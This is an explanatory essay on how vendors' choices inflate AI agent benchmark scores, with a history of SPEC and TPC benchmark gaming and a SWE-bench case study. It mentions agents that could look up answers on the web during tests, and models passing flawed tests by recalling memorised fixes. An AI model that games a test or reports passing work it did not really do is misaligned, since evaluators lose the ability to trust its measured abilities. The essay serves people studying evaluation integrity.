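# How agent benchmark results drift toward what vendors and sponsors want

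## How an agent benchmark score is produced and who makes each choice

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or a code editor. For example, a coding agent given a bug report opens the program's files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the errors and edits again until it stops. Buyers and researchers compare agents largely by their scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks the agent solved.

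A harness, which many papers call a scaffold, is the software between the model and the tasks. It gives the model its instructions and tools, manages its memory and sets its limits. A grader, which may be a test program, a human or another model, then decides whether the agent did the task. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating a model and a harness together. The guide also distinguishes what an agent reports from the outcome. A booking agent may say that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A grader that reads the message measures something different from one that queries the database, though both produce a percentage score.

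Many public scores are vendor-reported, meaning that the company selling the system publishes them from a run it carried out or arranged. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) describes how the comparison of AI models has largely moved from peer-reviewed papers to press releases and company blogs. In these releases, the vendor makes most of the choices that turn a run into a score.

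### One run from start to finish

A benchmark's authors choose its tasks, and many of them work in industry. Baack and colleagues collected the 231 benchmarks that eleven model builders highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025. Among the benchmarks' authors, 43.9% had an industry affiliation and 39.0% an academic one. The industry share was 64.5% for benchmarks that appeared in 2025 and were highlighted by Western builders. These figures do not measure how often a company highlighted a test its own staff wrote. Some benchmarks also have a sponsor, a party that pays for, owns or supplies the test and has an interest in its results.

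The vendor decides which benchmarks to show. In the same collection, 63.2% of the benchmarks appeared in only one vendor's announcements, so readers cannot use most of them to compare announcements from different vendors. Whoever runs a benchmark can also leave tasks out. OpenAI used only 477 of the 500 tasks in one coding test because of infrastructure problems.

Whoever runs the benchmark also chooses the instructions and tools, unless the benchmark prescribes them. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, by a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compares several public versions of one multiple-choice science test and finds that nearly all of them differ in wording and in default settings for randomness. These differences mattered little on that simple test, where one model's average score ranged from 74% to 80% across settings and repeated runs of a single setting varied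 about as much. For agents, Epoch AI considers the harness the largest influence on the result, with a difference of up to 15 percentage points for one model on a coding test. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists context, tool calls, retries, summaries of earlier steps and the decision to stop among the things a harness controls, and objects that published scores name only the model. No choice of harness is neutral, because a common harness makes models easier to compare but may understate a model that works best inside its maker's own product, while a harness built for each model shows more of what it can do but encourages tuning to the test.

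The next choice is how to limit steps, time, money and computing power. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out in a terminal, recommends memory and processor allowances, but the runner decides how strictly to enforce them. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same model and harness under six levels of enforcement. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than at the strictest level. Up to about three times the recommended allowance, the extra memory mostly prevented crashes, and the change in success rate was within the noise. Beyond that, the agent began to solve tasks that it could not solve before. The memory limit also affects which model looks better. On one statistics task, some models start by installing many software packages, which exhausts a tight memory limit before they write any of the solution,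 while others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit.

The score also depends on how many attempts the agent gets and how many must succeed. Pass@1 is the chance that an agent solves a task in one attempt, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports all three for an open coding model, which solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% when at least one of five attempts had to succeed, and 15.5% when all five had to. All three figures correctly describe the same agent, and the vendor chooses which to report unless the benchmark specifies one.

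The benchmark's authors usually write the grading code or instructions, but whoever runs the benchmark may rewrite them and, if a second model acts as judge, may choose that model. A bad grader can hide large differences between agents. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, in which an agent downloads trade records page by page and cleans them. The grader checked the form of the submission and the agent's own account of its work, and it gave invented records the same score, 0.987, as correct ones. The harness also handled retries, paging and duplicate removal, so a simple script with no AI model scored 96.8, against 97.5 for two leading models. Zhang and colleagues then left those decisions to the models and compared the submitted records with the true ones. Both changes were needed, and together they spread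 the scores of eight previously indistinguishable models from 0.974 down to zero.

When a task crashes, whoever runs the benchmark can count it as a failure, run it again, or remove it from the total. In Anthropic's first Terminal-Bench setup, as many as 6% of tasks failed because of machine errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Epoch AI counted errors as failures when it compared companies that host models, but for its public results it normally repeats runs until no errors remain.

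The vendor then picks which run to publish. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, one agent scored 0 of 28 points on a task in one run and 19 in another. Two models tied at 0.80 on their best runs, but one of them could not repeat that score.

Finally, the vendor chooses which rivals' scores to print beside its own. It can copy a rival's published score, take one from a public leaderboard, or run the rival's system itself. A score copied from a rival was produced with the rival's settings, and a new run may put the rival's model in a harness that nobody tuned for it. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below 3 points until both sides have documented and matched their setups.

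### An invented example

Suppose a company tests its agent on 500 tasks and the agent solves 350, or 70%. The company drops 25 of the 150 unsolved tasks, saying they would not run on its machines. It then adopts a more lenient grader, which accepts 15 of the remaining failures. Finally, it runs the whole test three times and publishes the best result.

| Choice | Solved | Counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
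| All tasks, strict grader, typical run | 350 | 500 | 70.0% |
| Drop 25 tasks that would not run | 350 | 475 | 73.7% |
| Accept 15 more solutions | 365 | 475 | 76.8% |
| Publish the best of three runs | varies | 475 | about 78.1% on average |

The last row assumes that scores from repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of three draws from a normal distribution is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, or about 1.3 points here. The assumption is realistic, since Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations between about 0.7 and 1.8 points when they ran twelve combinations of model, harness and settings ten times each on 500 coding tasks. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

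The company could defend each step, and none requires a false statement. If the 25 tasks resemble the rest, the agent would have solved about 70% or more of them on working machines, and dropping them gives a fair estimate. If they were hard tasks that crashed because the agent was struggling, dropping them inflates its score. Anthropic's experiment suggests the second explanation, at least for memory limits, because most of the tasks that crashed under strict enforcement would have failed anyway. The 15 extra solutions may be valid work that the strict grader wrongly rejected, or they may be wrong. Only the choice of the best run cannot be defended as an estimate of typical performance, though "best of three" would be an accurate label for it.

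An equally capable rival tested under the plain rule would score 70%, so the table would show this agent eight points ahead.

### Metric drift and where it comes from

Metric drift is a gradual change in what a score measures while its name stays the same. In the example, the name still refers to the share of tasks solved, but the number now measures the share of runnable tasks solved, by a looser standard and in a favorable run. The vendor's choices are one source of drift, and they can accumulate from one product launch to the next even if the test stays the same.

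Maintainers also change the test itself by repairing tasks, replacing graders and updating the software in which the agent works. Old and new scores may then not be comparable, even though they carry the same benchmark name. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports that after a harness is archived, corrections tend to appear as notes beside unchanged numbers. The repository of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, was archived in July 2026.

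Results also drift when developers who know how a benchmark works tune a model or harness to it, or when its tasks or answers end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. Contamination can happen without anyone choosing it, because developers train models on large amounts of public text and many benchmarks are public. An agent with web access may also find the answers during the test. Published settings show a vendor's choices, and version numbers show changes to the test, but neither shows what was in a model's training data. Some benchmarks therefore keep a held-out set of tasks that the developers of the tested systems never receive.

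The worry that targets distort measures is older than AI benchmarks. In the early 1970s central banks began to steer by whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most closely. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart concluded that any stable pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In a later account, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a throwaway line based on limited observation. Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in 1997 about British universities. Goodhart also makes a point in his account that bears on sponsors, which is that authorities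 that set a target often want to show that somebody has met it, and may hold back when they notice manipulation.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar observation, arguably before Goodhart, according to *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more "corruption pressures" it attracts and the more apt it is to distort the processes it is meant to monitor. One of Campbell's cases resembles a vendor-run benchmark. In Texarkana, in the United States, contractors taught schoolchildren for fees that depended on gains in test scores, and an outside evaluator found that they were teaching the answers to items on the final test. Campbell's law fits the benchmark case more closely than Goodhart's because it concerns the people who apply the pressure,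 whereas Goodhart's concerns a correlation that fails under pressure.

*Rankings and Reactivity* (Espeland and Sauder, 2007) is a sociological study of how ordinary institutions come to behave this way, based on American law schools and the magazine rankings that compare them. Espeland and Sauder use "reactivity" to mean people changing their behaviour because they are being measured. Schools moved money towards whatever the ranking counted and redefined parts of their staff's work around it. Some also gamed the figures, for example by placing applicants with low admission-test scores in part-time programmes, whose students the ranking left out. Like dropping the 25 tasks, this changes what the average includes without falsifying any entry. Many of the people involved doubted the rankings but still felt they had to respond, because applicants and employers used them.

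Drift can also lower a score. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes eight valid solutions that the graders of a desktop-computer test missed because the agents had taken an unexpected route. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* reports that when recorded runs of a customer-service benchmark were regraded with new criteria or an incompletely rebuilt environment, the changes in score ranged from a gain of 2.5 points to a loss of 82, and the software raised no error. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After an Anthropic researcher found the faults, the company fixed them and used a less restrictive harness, and the score rose to 95%. A vendor has much more reason to look for mistakes that lower its score than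 for mistakes that raise it, so even honest repairs can push published scores upward.

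## How computer makers bent performance tests, and the rules that followed

In the 1980s computer makers tested their own machines' performance, chose the settings and advertised the results, much as AI companies now do with agent scores. Rivals and buyers stopped believing the numbers. Over the next decade the industry developed the safeguards that agent benchmarks now borrow, including fixed specifications, full disclosure reports and independent audits. A fixed specification is a written, versioned rule for how to run a test so that two runs are comparable.

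### The matrix300 program

Early processor tests were short programs such as Dhrystone and Whetstone. In the chapter *Overview of the SPEC Benchmarks*, Dixit, an IBM employee, lists their faults: nobody controlled the source code, the programs fitted inside a processor's cache (its small, fast memory), and they were open to compiler tricks. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, so a better one can raise a score on unchanged hardware. In October 1988 Apollo, Hewlett-Packard, MIPS and Sun founded the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) with the trade paper *E. E. Times*. SPEC's first suite, released a year later, had ten programs, most of them real applications such as a circuit simulator. Each program's score was its speed relative to an old reference machine, the VAX-11/780, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the ten.

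One program, matrix300, only multiplied matrices and spent 99% of its time in a single line of code. SPEC had included it to test the memory system. According to *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a textbook supplement, several companies bought or developed compilers that split the matrices into blocks small enough to stay in the cache, so the processor rarely had to wait for memory. On an IBM Powerstation 550, the enhanced compiler made matrix300 more than nine times faster and had almost no effect on eight of the ten programs. The machine now ran matrix300 about 730 times as fast as the VAX, and the other programs about 30 to 140 times as fast.

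A ninefold gain on one program in ten raises the geometric mean by about 25%, because the tenth root of nine is about 1.25. To a buyer, the machine would have looked a quarter faster, though it ran most software at its old speed. Matrix300 no longer measured what SPEC had included it to measure, even though blocking is a sound technique that helps other programs with large matrices and no vendor had to misreport a run time to benefit from it.

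SPEC dropped matrix300 in January 1992, when it replaced the suite. Dixit mentions the inflated results on matrix300 and a similar program, nasa7, and adds that some programs had begun to finish too quickly to time accurately. Replacing programs removes the advantage vendors have built up on the old ones, but it also means that new results can't be compared directly with earlier ones. SPEC later made replacement a policy. Reilly (1996), in *Fading Into The Sunset*, announced the end of the 1992 suite and gave "a moving target" as one reason for its successor, in the hope that vendors would gain less from tuning to particular programs.

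### Two scores instead of one

IBM's result had also depended on special compiler settings that it used for matrix300 and nasa7 but not for the other eight programs. Replacing the programs would not prevent this, because vendors could tune for each new one. SPEC therefore adopted a second, plainer score called the baseline, partly on a proposal from Hewlett-Packard, as Tech Monitor reported. SPEC then weakened the rule, and Tech Monitor later reported that vendors would only have to make baseline results "available", not print them beside the higher figures. With the 1995 suite, SPEC made the baseline mandatory in every report.

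SPEC's *Run and Reporting Rules for CPU95 Suites* required vendors to produce a baseline score by compiling all programs in a given language with the same compiler and the same settings, including at most four optimisation settings. The rules banned settings that make the compiler assume something about a program without checking it, because these can make other software crash or give wrong answers. Vendors could add a "peak" score, with each program tuned separately. Readers who have both scores can see how much of the result comes from tuning. However, vendors have to do extra runs, and somebody has to keep deciding which settings the baseline allows. The limit of four no longer applied by 2023, when one baseline result used at least seven optimisation settings.

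SPEC also stopped letting testers report their best run. Under the 1995 rules, they had to report the median of at least three runs. For the current suite, CPU 2026, testers may run everything three times and report the median, or twice and report the slower time. The extra runs mostly require machine time, and SPEC's examples of full runs take between 5 and 30 hours.

### The Intel compiler ruling

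Since 1995 SPEC had also required that an optimisation help a class of programs larger than its own suite. This rule is harder to enforce. In early 2024, for example, SPEC added a note to a large group of results produced with a version of Intel's compiler, including a score of 282 for an xFusion server published the previous April (SPEC, 2023). According to the note, the compiler sped up one test program, xalancbmk, by using "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" for a narrowly applicable transformation. SPEC said it would publish no more results that used the optimisation.

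SPEC did not remove the results, and the 282 is still on the page, kept "for historical reference". The note does not call the results non-compliant, so the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* is stronger than SPEC's wording supports. The note also gives no total. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) was the first report, and the site soon raised its count to over 2,500. Tom's Hardware put the count at more than 2,600.

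The optimisation raised overall scores moderately. Fudzilla (2024) cites an estimate by the hardware site Phoronix of about 9% on one kind of integer score and 4% on another. Since xalancbmk is one of ten programs in a geometric mean, a 9% overall gain means xalancbmk ran about 2.4 times as fast. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compares two servers with nearly identical processor cores. The newer one, tested with a later compiler that lacked the optimisation, was faster on nine programs but clearly slower on xalancbmk.

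The ruling does not show what Intel's developers intended. Engineers who check every compiler version against the same programs can arrive at a narrow optimisation without intending to. SPEC was slow to catch this one. The xFusion result used a compiler built in March 2022, so the optimisation had been in use for nearly two years when the notes appeared, and Intel had already dropped it from newer versions. SPEC employs no independent auditor. It assumes that testers are honest, and its members review one another's results before SPEC posts them. This system costs little, but the reviewers passed more than two thousand results that used the optimisation before SPEC objected.

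SPEC's rules for CPU 2026 define a "benchmark special" as a method tuned so narrowly to a SPEC program that it would not reasonably apply to independently written software. A method fails if it recognises a SPEC program by its name or depends on information that could only have come from the benchmark. It passes if it speeds up part of an independent, real-world program by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of ten runs with the method on to the median of ten with it off. If a method meets both conditions or neither, the committee has to use its judgment.

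Even under these rules, a new compiler can speed up one program far more than the rest. Days after the 2026 suite came out, ServeTheHome's *The Case For Compilers* compared two versions of LLVM, a widely used compiler, on three machines. With the newer version, an encryption program called sealcrypto ran 63%, 90% and 129% faster, while the speed of most other integer programs barely changed. ServeTheHome could not tell which of LLVM's many changes was responsible. It may be an ordinary improvement that also helps other software, as blocking was in 1991.

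### DebitCredit and the founding of the TPC

From the mid-1980s, database companies exploited a loose test called TP1 in their advertising. It imitated the work of a bank's cash machines but left out the network and the customers' pauses between keystrokes, which inflated the speeds. In April 1985, Jim Gray and 24 colleagues anonymously published a stricter test, DebitCredit, in the magazine *Datamation*. *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998) is an account of what followed, written from inside the organisation that took over the test.

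Several of Gray's conditions each prevented a specific trick. Vendors had to include the network and the users in the test. The number of users and the size of the database had to grow with the claimed speed, so a fast machine could not set a record on a tiny database. The system had to finish 95% of transactions within a second, so it could not raise throughput by making customers wait. Vendors, who had often quoted only part of the cost, had to publish the price of everything they used, including five years of maintenance.

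Nobody enforced any of this, and vendors went on using TP1 and running DebitCredit without the requirements that slowed them down. In August 1988 the industry analyst Omri Serlin persuaded eight companies to form the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), which published its own version of the test, TPC-A, in November 1989. TPC-A loosened the response-time limit to 90% of transactions within two seconds, but required a full disclosure report of the test data with each result. The members' commercial interests affected the council's tests. Makers of servers and database software wanted a test without terminals or a network, and in 1990 the council gave them one, TPC-B, despite the objection that it would produce artificially high speeds and low prices.

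A disclosure report lets a competitor check whether a vendor skipped part of the test. The council received complaints as soon as results came out, but had no procedure for handling them. During 1990 and 1991, it assigned a technical board to investigate challenges. The full council then voted and could remove the result as a penalty. In June 1991, it added fair-use rules for advertising because companies were making claims that went well beyond their approved results. Shanley writes that the council has ordered retractions and levied fines, but concedes that journalists and users still thought it did too little.

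### Oracle's discrete transactions

In 1992 Oracle released version 7 of its database with a feature called discrete transactions. The database normally records old values so that it can undo a failed transaction and show a long-running query the data as they stood when the query began. A discrete transaction holds its changes until the end and keeps no such record. This makes it faster, but it cannot read its own changes or alter the same block of data twice, and a long query that runs into the altered data fails with an error.

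Levine (1992), in *Oracle TPC Benchmarks and "discrete transactions"*, observed that Oracle's discrete transactions feature suited the TPC's simple bank transaction very well. On one VAX computer, the TPC-B result rose from 153 transactions per second with Oracle 6 to 315 with Oracle 7. Levine worked at Tandem, another computer maker, but wrote in his own name. He did not credit the whole gain to the feature, since Oracle had also changed how the test looked up accounts and had probably improved the database in other ways.

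In April 1993 the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding discrete transactions solely to inflate its TPC-A results. Oracle answered that it had followed the specification, which did not mention features made for the test. Shanley grants that this answer was partly justified. A newsgroup reply from that summer, *Re: Oracle threatens to sue Standish over an article* (1993), defends the feature on the grounds that it met the standard requirements for reliable transactions and resembled a mechanism IBM had introduced in 1976, almost ten years before DebitCredit existed.

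*Discrete Transactions and benchmark cheating* (2007), a blog post by someone who had worked on a competing database at DEC, takes the opposing view. The DEC team could not think of a real application that could use the feature, so DEC pushed hard for a rule against benchmark specials. The post also acknowledges that the TPC's tests had inspired features in DEC's own database, some of them of fairly narrow use. DEC's condition was that some class of real applications could benefit. By that standard, a feature is acceptable if customers can use it, whatever the vendor's motive, and outsiders can investigate a feature's usefulness far more easily than they can establish why it was built.

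The TPC never ruled on Oracle's feature. In September 1993 it passed Clause 0.2, which bans anything that has no corresponding use in real applications and "whose primary purpose is performance optimization of TPC benchmark results". The clause took effect in June 1994. Oracle chose not to test the feature against it and withdrew all its results by October. The clause stops vendors from hiding a test-only component inside a product that is on sale, which the older requirement to use commercially available software had not done. It also burdens honest vendors, who may have to defend a new, specialised feature before many customers have tried it.

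Later in 1993 the council also stopped relying on challenges after publication and required a certified auditor to approve every result before the vendor could publicise it, because a record that is later withdrawn has usually already influenced buyers. TPC's *Sun Starfire Enterprise 10000 using Oracle8i* (1999), a disclosure report, for example, names the auditor and lists prices for the parts and for five years of maintenance. The price rules exclude individually negotiated discounts, so a vendor cannot improve its ratio of price to performance with a deal unavailable to other buyers. In another report the TPC records a repeat run within 0.5% of the published speed.

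Shanley says that running TPC tests cost each company hundreds of thousands of dollars, and sometimes millions. He also considers the audits very effective, but he was writing for the TPC and doesn't say how many errors the auditors caught.

Results kept drifting even when vendors followed the rules. The best TPC-A result rose from 33 transactions per second in 1990 to 3,692, a factor of 111, but Shanley says real systems did not improve that much. The first results came from poorly tuned systems, and vendors then learned from one another how to run the test. Better hardware and software, including fixes for faults the test had exposed, account for another part of the rise. He does not estimate how much each factor contributed.

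### Speech tests with withheld answers

SPEC and the TPC left vendors in charge of running the tests, but in speech recognition the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took control of the answers and the scoring. Under *The 1997 Hub-5NE Evaluation Plan* (1997), participants in a test of conversational speech were to receive the recordings on 29 August and return their systems' transcripts by 19 September. In a broadcast-news test the same year, the organisers withheld the annotation of the test recordings until participants had submitted their results, according to *The 1997 Hub-4NE Evaluation Plan for Recognition of Broadcast News* (1997). Twenty years later, NIST (2018) used the same order in a pilot evaluation, with test data in May, system output due in June, and scores and reference answers in July.

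A participant in such a test cannot tune its system to the answers, soften the grading or drop the recordings it did badly on. But it has the recordings for three weeks and could in principle have people transcribe them, so the method still depends on some trust. The main drawback is that the recordings cannot be reused for a blind test once the answers are out, so the organisers have to collect and transcribe new ones. NIST's *OpenASR20 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2020) and *OpenASR21 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2021) also include rules and restrictions on publishing results.

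### Which rules carry over to agents

Of SPEC's rules, disclosure is the easiest to apply to agent benchmarks. Listing the harness, the limits, the number of attempts and the treatment of crashes takes little work, because whoever ran the test already has the information. But SPEC also expects later testers to be able to obtain the same components and repeat the result. A company that serves its model over the internet can change or withdraw it, and then nobody can test the system described by the published settings. Records of the runs would at least let others check the grading.

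Reporting both baseline and peak scores suits agents well, because the choice of harness raises the same difficulty that compiler settings did. A vendor could report one score from a common harness and another from its own product, and the gap would show how much the harness contributes. Somebody would have to update the common harness as models change, probably more often than SPEC has revised its baseline. Full price reporting matters too, since spending more on attempts or computing time can often raise an agent's score. SPEC's rules illustrate the problem with an invented example in which one company scores 1,000 with 50 chips and its rival scores 999 with 25.

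Rules against benchmark specials are much harder to transfer to agents. An engineer can switch off one compiler optimisation and measure the difference, but cannot switch off what a model has learned from training on tasks that resemble the test. Harness features can be switched off, but noise between runs can hide their effect. For the hypothetical agent that solves 70% of 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, SPEC's threshold of 1.75% would be a gain of about 1.2 points. Ten runs with the feature and ten without take 10,000 task attempts. The difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 0.7 points, so a real 1.2-point gain could easily go undetected.

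Auditing results before publication can take too long for agents. The TPC priced systems over five years, and a vendor could spread the cost of an audited result over a long period of sales. An agent's maker may replace the model within months, so the same audit takes up more of the product's life and may certify a version customers have already stopped using. Outside evaluators who rerun agent tests today have the same time limit. Withholding the answers suits this pace better if somebody pays for new tasks, but it protects an agent test less than a speech test when the agent can search the web.

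Agent tests also become outdated faster than SPEC's suites. SPEC's 1992 suite lasted about four years and its 2017 suite nine, and SPEC has published a timetable for the move to the 2026 suite. Three months after the launch, vendors who submit old-suite results to SPEC's website must add new-suite results, and after six months SPEC stops accepting the old ones. The overlap gives readers some machines with both scores, which helps because SPEC offers no formula for converting one into the other. The dates apply to every vendor, whereas a company that decides by itself when to retire a test can do so knowing its own scores.

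## SWE-bench: a coding test revised, adopted and retired by a company it ranked

OpenAI withdrew its support from two coding benchmarks in 2026, each time while a rival's model held the top score. Both benchmarks descend from SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023. OpenAI had helped revise the first, and it had recommended the second to the industry less than five months before retracting the recommendation.

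SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where many programmers develop software in public. A user of a program files an issue, which may be a bug report or a feature request. Somebody later resolves it with a patch, a set of edits to the code, and adds tests that fail without the patch. SWE-bench gives the agent the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. The agent has to write its own patch without seeing the tests. The grader then checks that the tests that failed on the old code now pass, and that tests that passed before still do. If any of these tests fails, the agent has not solved the task.

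The original benchmark has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The tests make grading easy and repeatable, but the programmers who wrote them were checking one particular fix and had no reason to allow for every other solution.

### Devin's score on a quarter of the tasks

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition launched Devin, an agent for software development. Cognition's *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* reported a SWE-bench score of 13.86%, compared with a previous best of 1.96%, or 4.80% for a model that had been told which files to edit. Cognition also disclosed that Devin had attempted only a random quarter of the tasks. Devin solved 79 of the 570 tasks it attempted.

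Testing on a random sample is a fair shortcut, and the SWE-bench paper had used it too. With 570 tasks, chance in the selection could plausibly have moved the score by about 2.5 points either way, far less than Devin's lead. The comparison with earlier systems is harder to interpret, because those were language models that wrote a patch from the files they received, while Devin could explore the whole project, run code, read the errors and try again for up to 45 minutes. Devin's lead therefore reflects both its model and its harness. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) concedes that neither baseline is strictly comparable and uses the higher one in its chart.

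Cognition wrote the harness for its own product, but took several precautions against an inflated score. It deleted each project's later history so that Devin could not look up the real fix, restored the test files in case Devin had altered them, and read the successful runs to check for answers copied from the internet. It also published Devin's patches so outsiders could regrade them without access to Devin.

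In a side experiment, Cognition gave Devin the hidden tests for 100 tasks, and the success rate rose to 23%. One of these tasks required an error message with exact wording that no agent could have known in advance. Cognition concluded that a perfect score was impossible without seeing the tests. Nearly two years later, OpenAI cited similar faults as a reason to retire the benchmark's successor.

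### How OpenAI cut the test to 500 tasks

OpenAI used SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging whether a model has become dangerous, so a test that understated what models could do was a safety problem for the company as well as a marketing one. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task, and a severe objection from any one of them removed it. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject a valid solution and 38.3% for vague descriptions. These and other objections removed 68.3% of the tasks. From the remaining 540 or so, OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators chose 500, keeping as many of the difficult, time-consuming ones as possible, and called the result SWE-bench Verified.

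OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 16% on the old test and 33.2% on the new one, with no change to the model. To check whether easier tasks explained the jump, OpenAI compared success rates on tasks that developers expected to take about the same time, and found that the rates had risen within these groups. Dropping hard tasks would have left those rates roughly unchanged, so the result supports OpenAI's explanation that it had mostly removed impossible ones. The evidence was clearest for the two easiest groups, which contained most of the tasks.

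OpenAI, whose models competed on the test, had now decided which tasks counted. There is no sign that the revision favoured its models over anyone else's. OpenAI published the developers' ratings for every task they had reviewed, and warned that some of the tasks had probably appeared in models' training data because the projects were public.

The revision also left vendors free to choose their harnesses. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier subset, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness. Vendors of coding products built their own. The *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* from one of them, Verdent, gives results for one attempt and for three, and finds that one-attempt scores for the same Claude model differ by up to 1.2 points depending on which company hosts it. A three-attempt score counts a task as solved if any of the three patches passes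 the hidden tests, but a customer would have to choose among the patches without those tests.

### GPT-5 and the 23 missing tasks

In August 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 69.1% for its earlier model o3. OpenAI explains in a note in *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) that both scores omit 23 of the 500 tasks because those 23 did not run reliably on its machines. The note lists the omitted tasks.

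A score of 74.9% on 477 tasks means about 357 were solved. No whole number of tasks gives exactly that percentage, so it is presumably an average over several runs. Counting the missing 23 tasks as failures lowers the score to about 71.5% of the full 500. If GPT-5 had solved all 23 on working machines, it would have scored about 76.1%. If it had solved them at the same rate as the others, its score would have stayed at 74.9%.

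The evidence suggests that 71.5% is too harsh. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaves out 16 tasks for the same kind of reason. Epoch AI calculated that dropping them from another group's full run of GPT-5 mini would have changed the score from 59.9% to 59.8%, and 11 of the 16 had been solved in at least one public run. This evidence is indirect because OpenAI's list is longer, but broken installations seem a more likely explanation for the omissions than hard tasks.

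The smaller total did not distort the comparison between GPT-5 and o3 either, because OpenAI ran all its models on the same tasks, according to *Introducing GPT‑5*. GPT-5 did get an extra instruction to verify its solutions thoroughly, which OpenAI said had not helped o3. Comparisons with other companies' models are less reliable. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and later repaired the rest so that it could run all 500. Launch announcements therefore reported scores out of 477, 489 and 500 under the same benchmark name, and a lead of a point or two could depend on which tasks a company had managed to install.

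### The audit of February 2026

Over the next six months, the best published score rose slowly from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) attributed them to the test and announced that the company would stop reporting scores on it.

The auditors started from 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The auditors found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details of the original fix that a correct solution did not need. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned. The remaining 7 had other problems.

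The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked because o3, a strong model, kept failing them. Impossible tests are one cause of repeated failure, so the sample was bound to contain more than its share. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500. That is still well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI had once estimated, and the real share could be higher, since nobody audited the other 362. The selection would also have missed most tests that accept incomplete work, because o3 would usually have passed them.

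One of the 82 tasks comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user complained that its component for drawing diagrams of programs ignored type hints, which are notes on what kind of data a piece of code expects. The programmer who fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`. The tests import that function by name, but the user's complaint doesn't mention it. An agent that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails as soon as the tests start, before they check its diagrams.

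An agent could still pass this test if it had seen pylint's later code in training and recalled the name. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required an option called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the option from around version 4.1. Faulty tests and contamination thus reinforce each other, because an agent that recalls the original fix can pass tests that reject other correct solutions.

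To look for memorisation elsewhere, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task: OpenAI's own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per task and could see the original fix. All three models reproduced parts of some fixes or task descriptions word for word. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the old code, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix when given little more than the task's ID number. Because GPT-5 might have revealed the answers in its questions, a second model checked the strongest cases for hints.

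This is good evidence that each model had seen some of the material in training. OpenAI also reported that models did better on tasks they had seen, but it did not publish how much better, how many tasks each model had memorized, or how many points this added to each model's score. The audit therefore cannot show which company's scores contamination had raised most.

Anthropic kept reporting scores on the test. In June 2026 it reported that Claude Fable 5 had scored 95.0%, or 475 of the 500 tasks, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Even if Fable 5 solved all 418 tasks in which OpenAI had found no fault, it must also have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI considered faulty. The model may have memorized the fixes or guessed the missing details from the surrounding code. Anthropic may also have run repaired versions of some tests, or OpenAI's engineers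 may have been too quick to call tasks impossible. The published totals don't show which of these explanations is correct.

### SWE-Bench Pro

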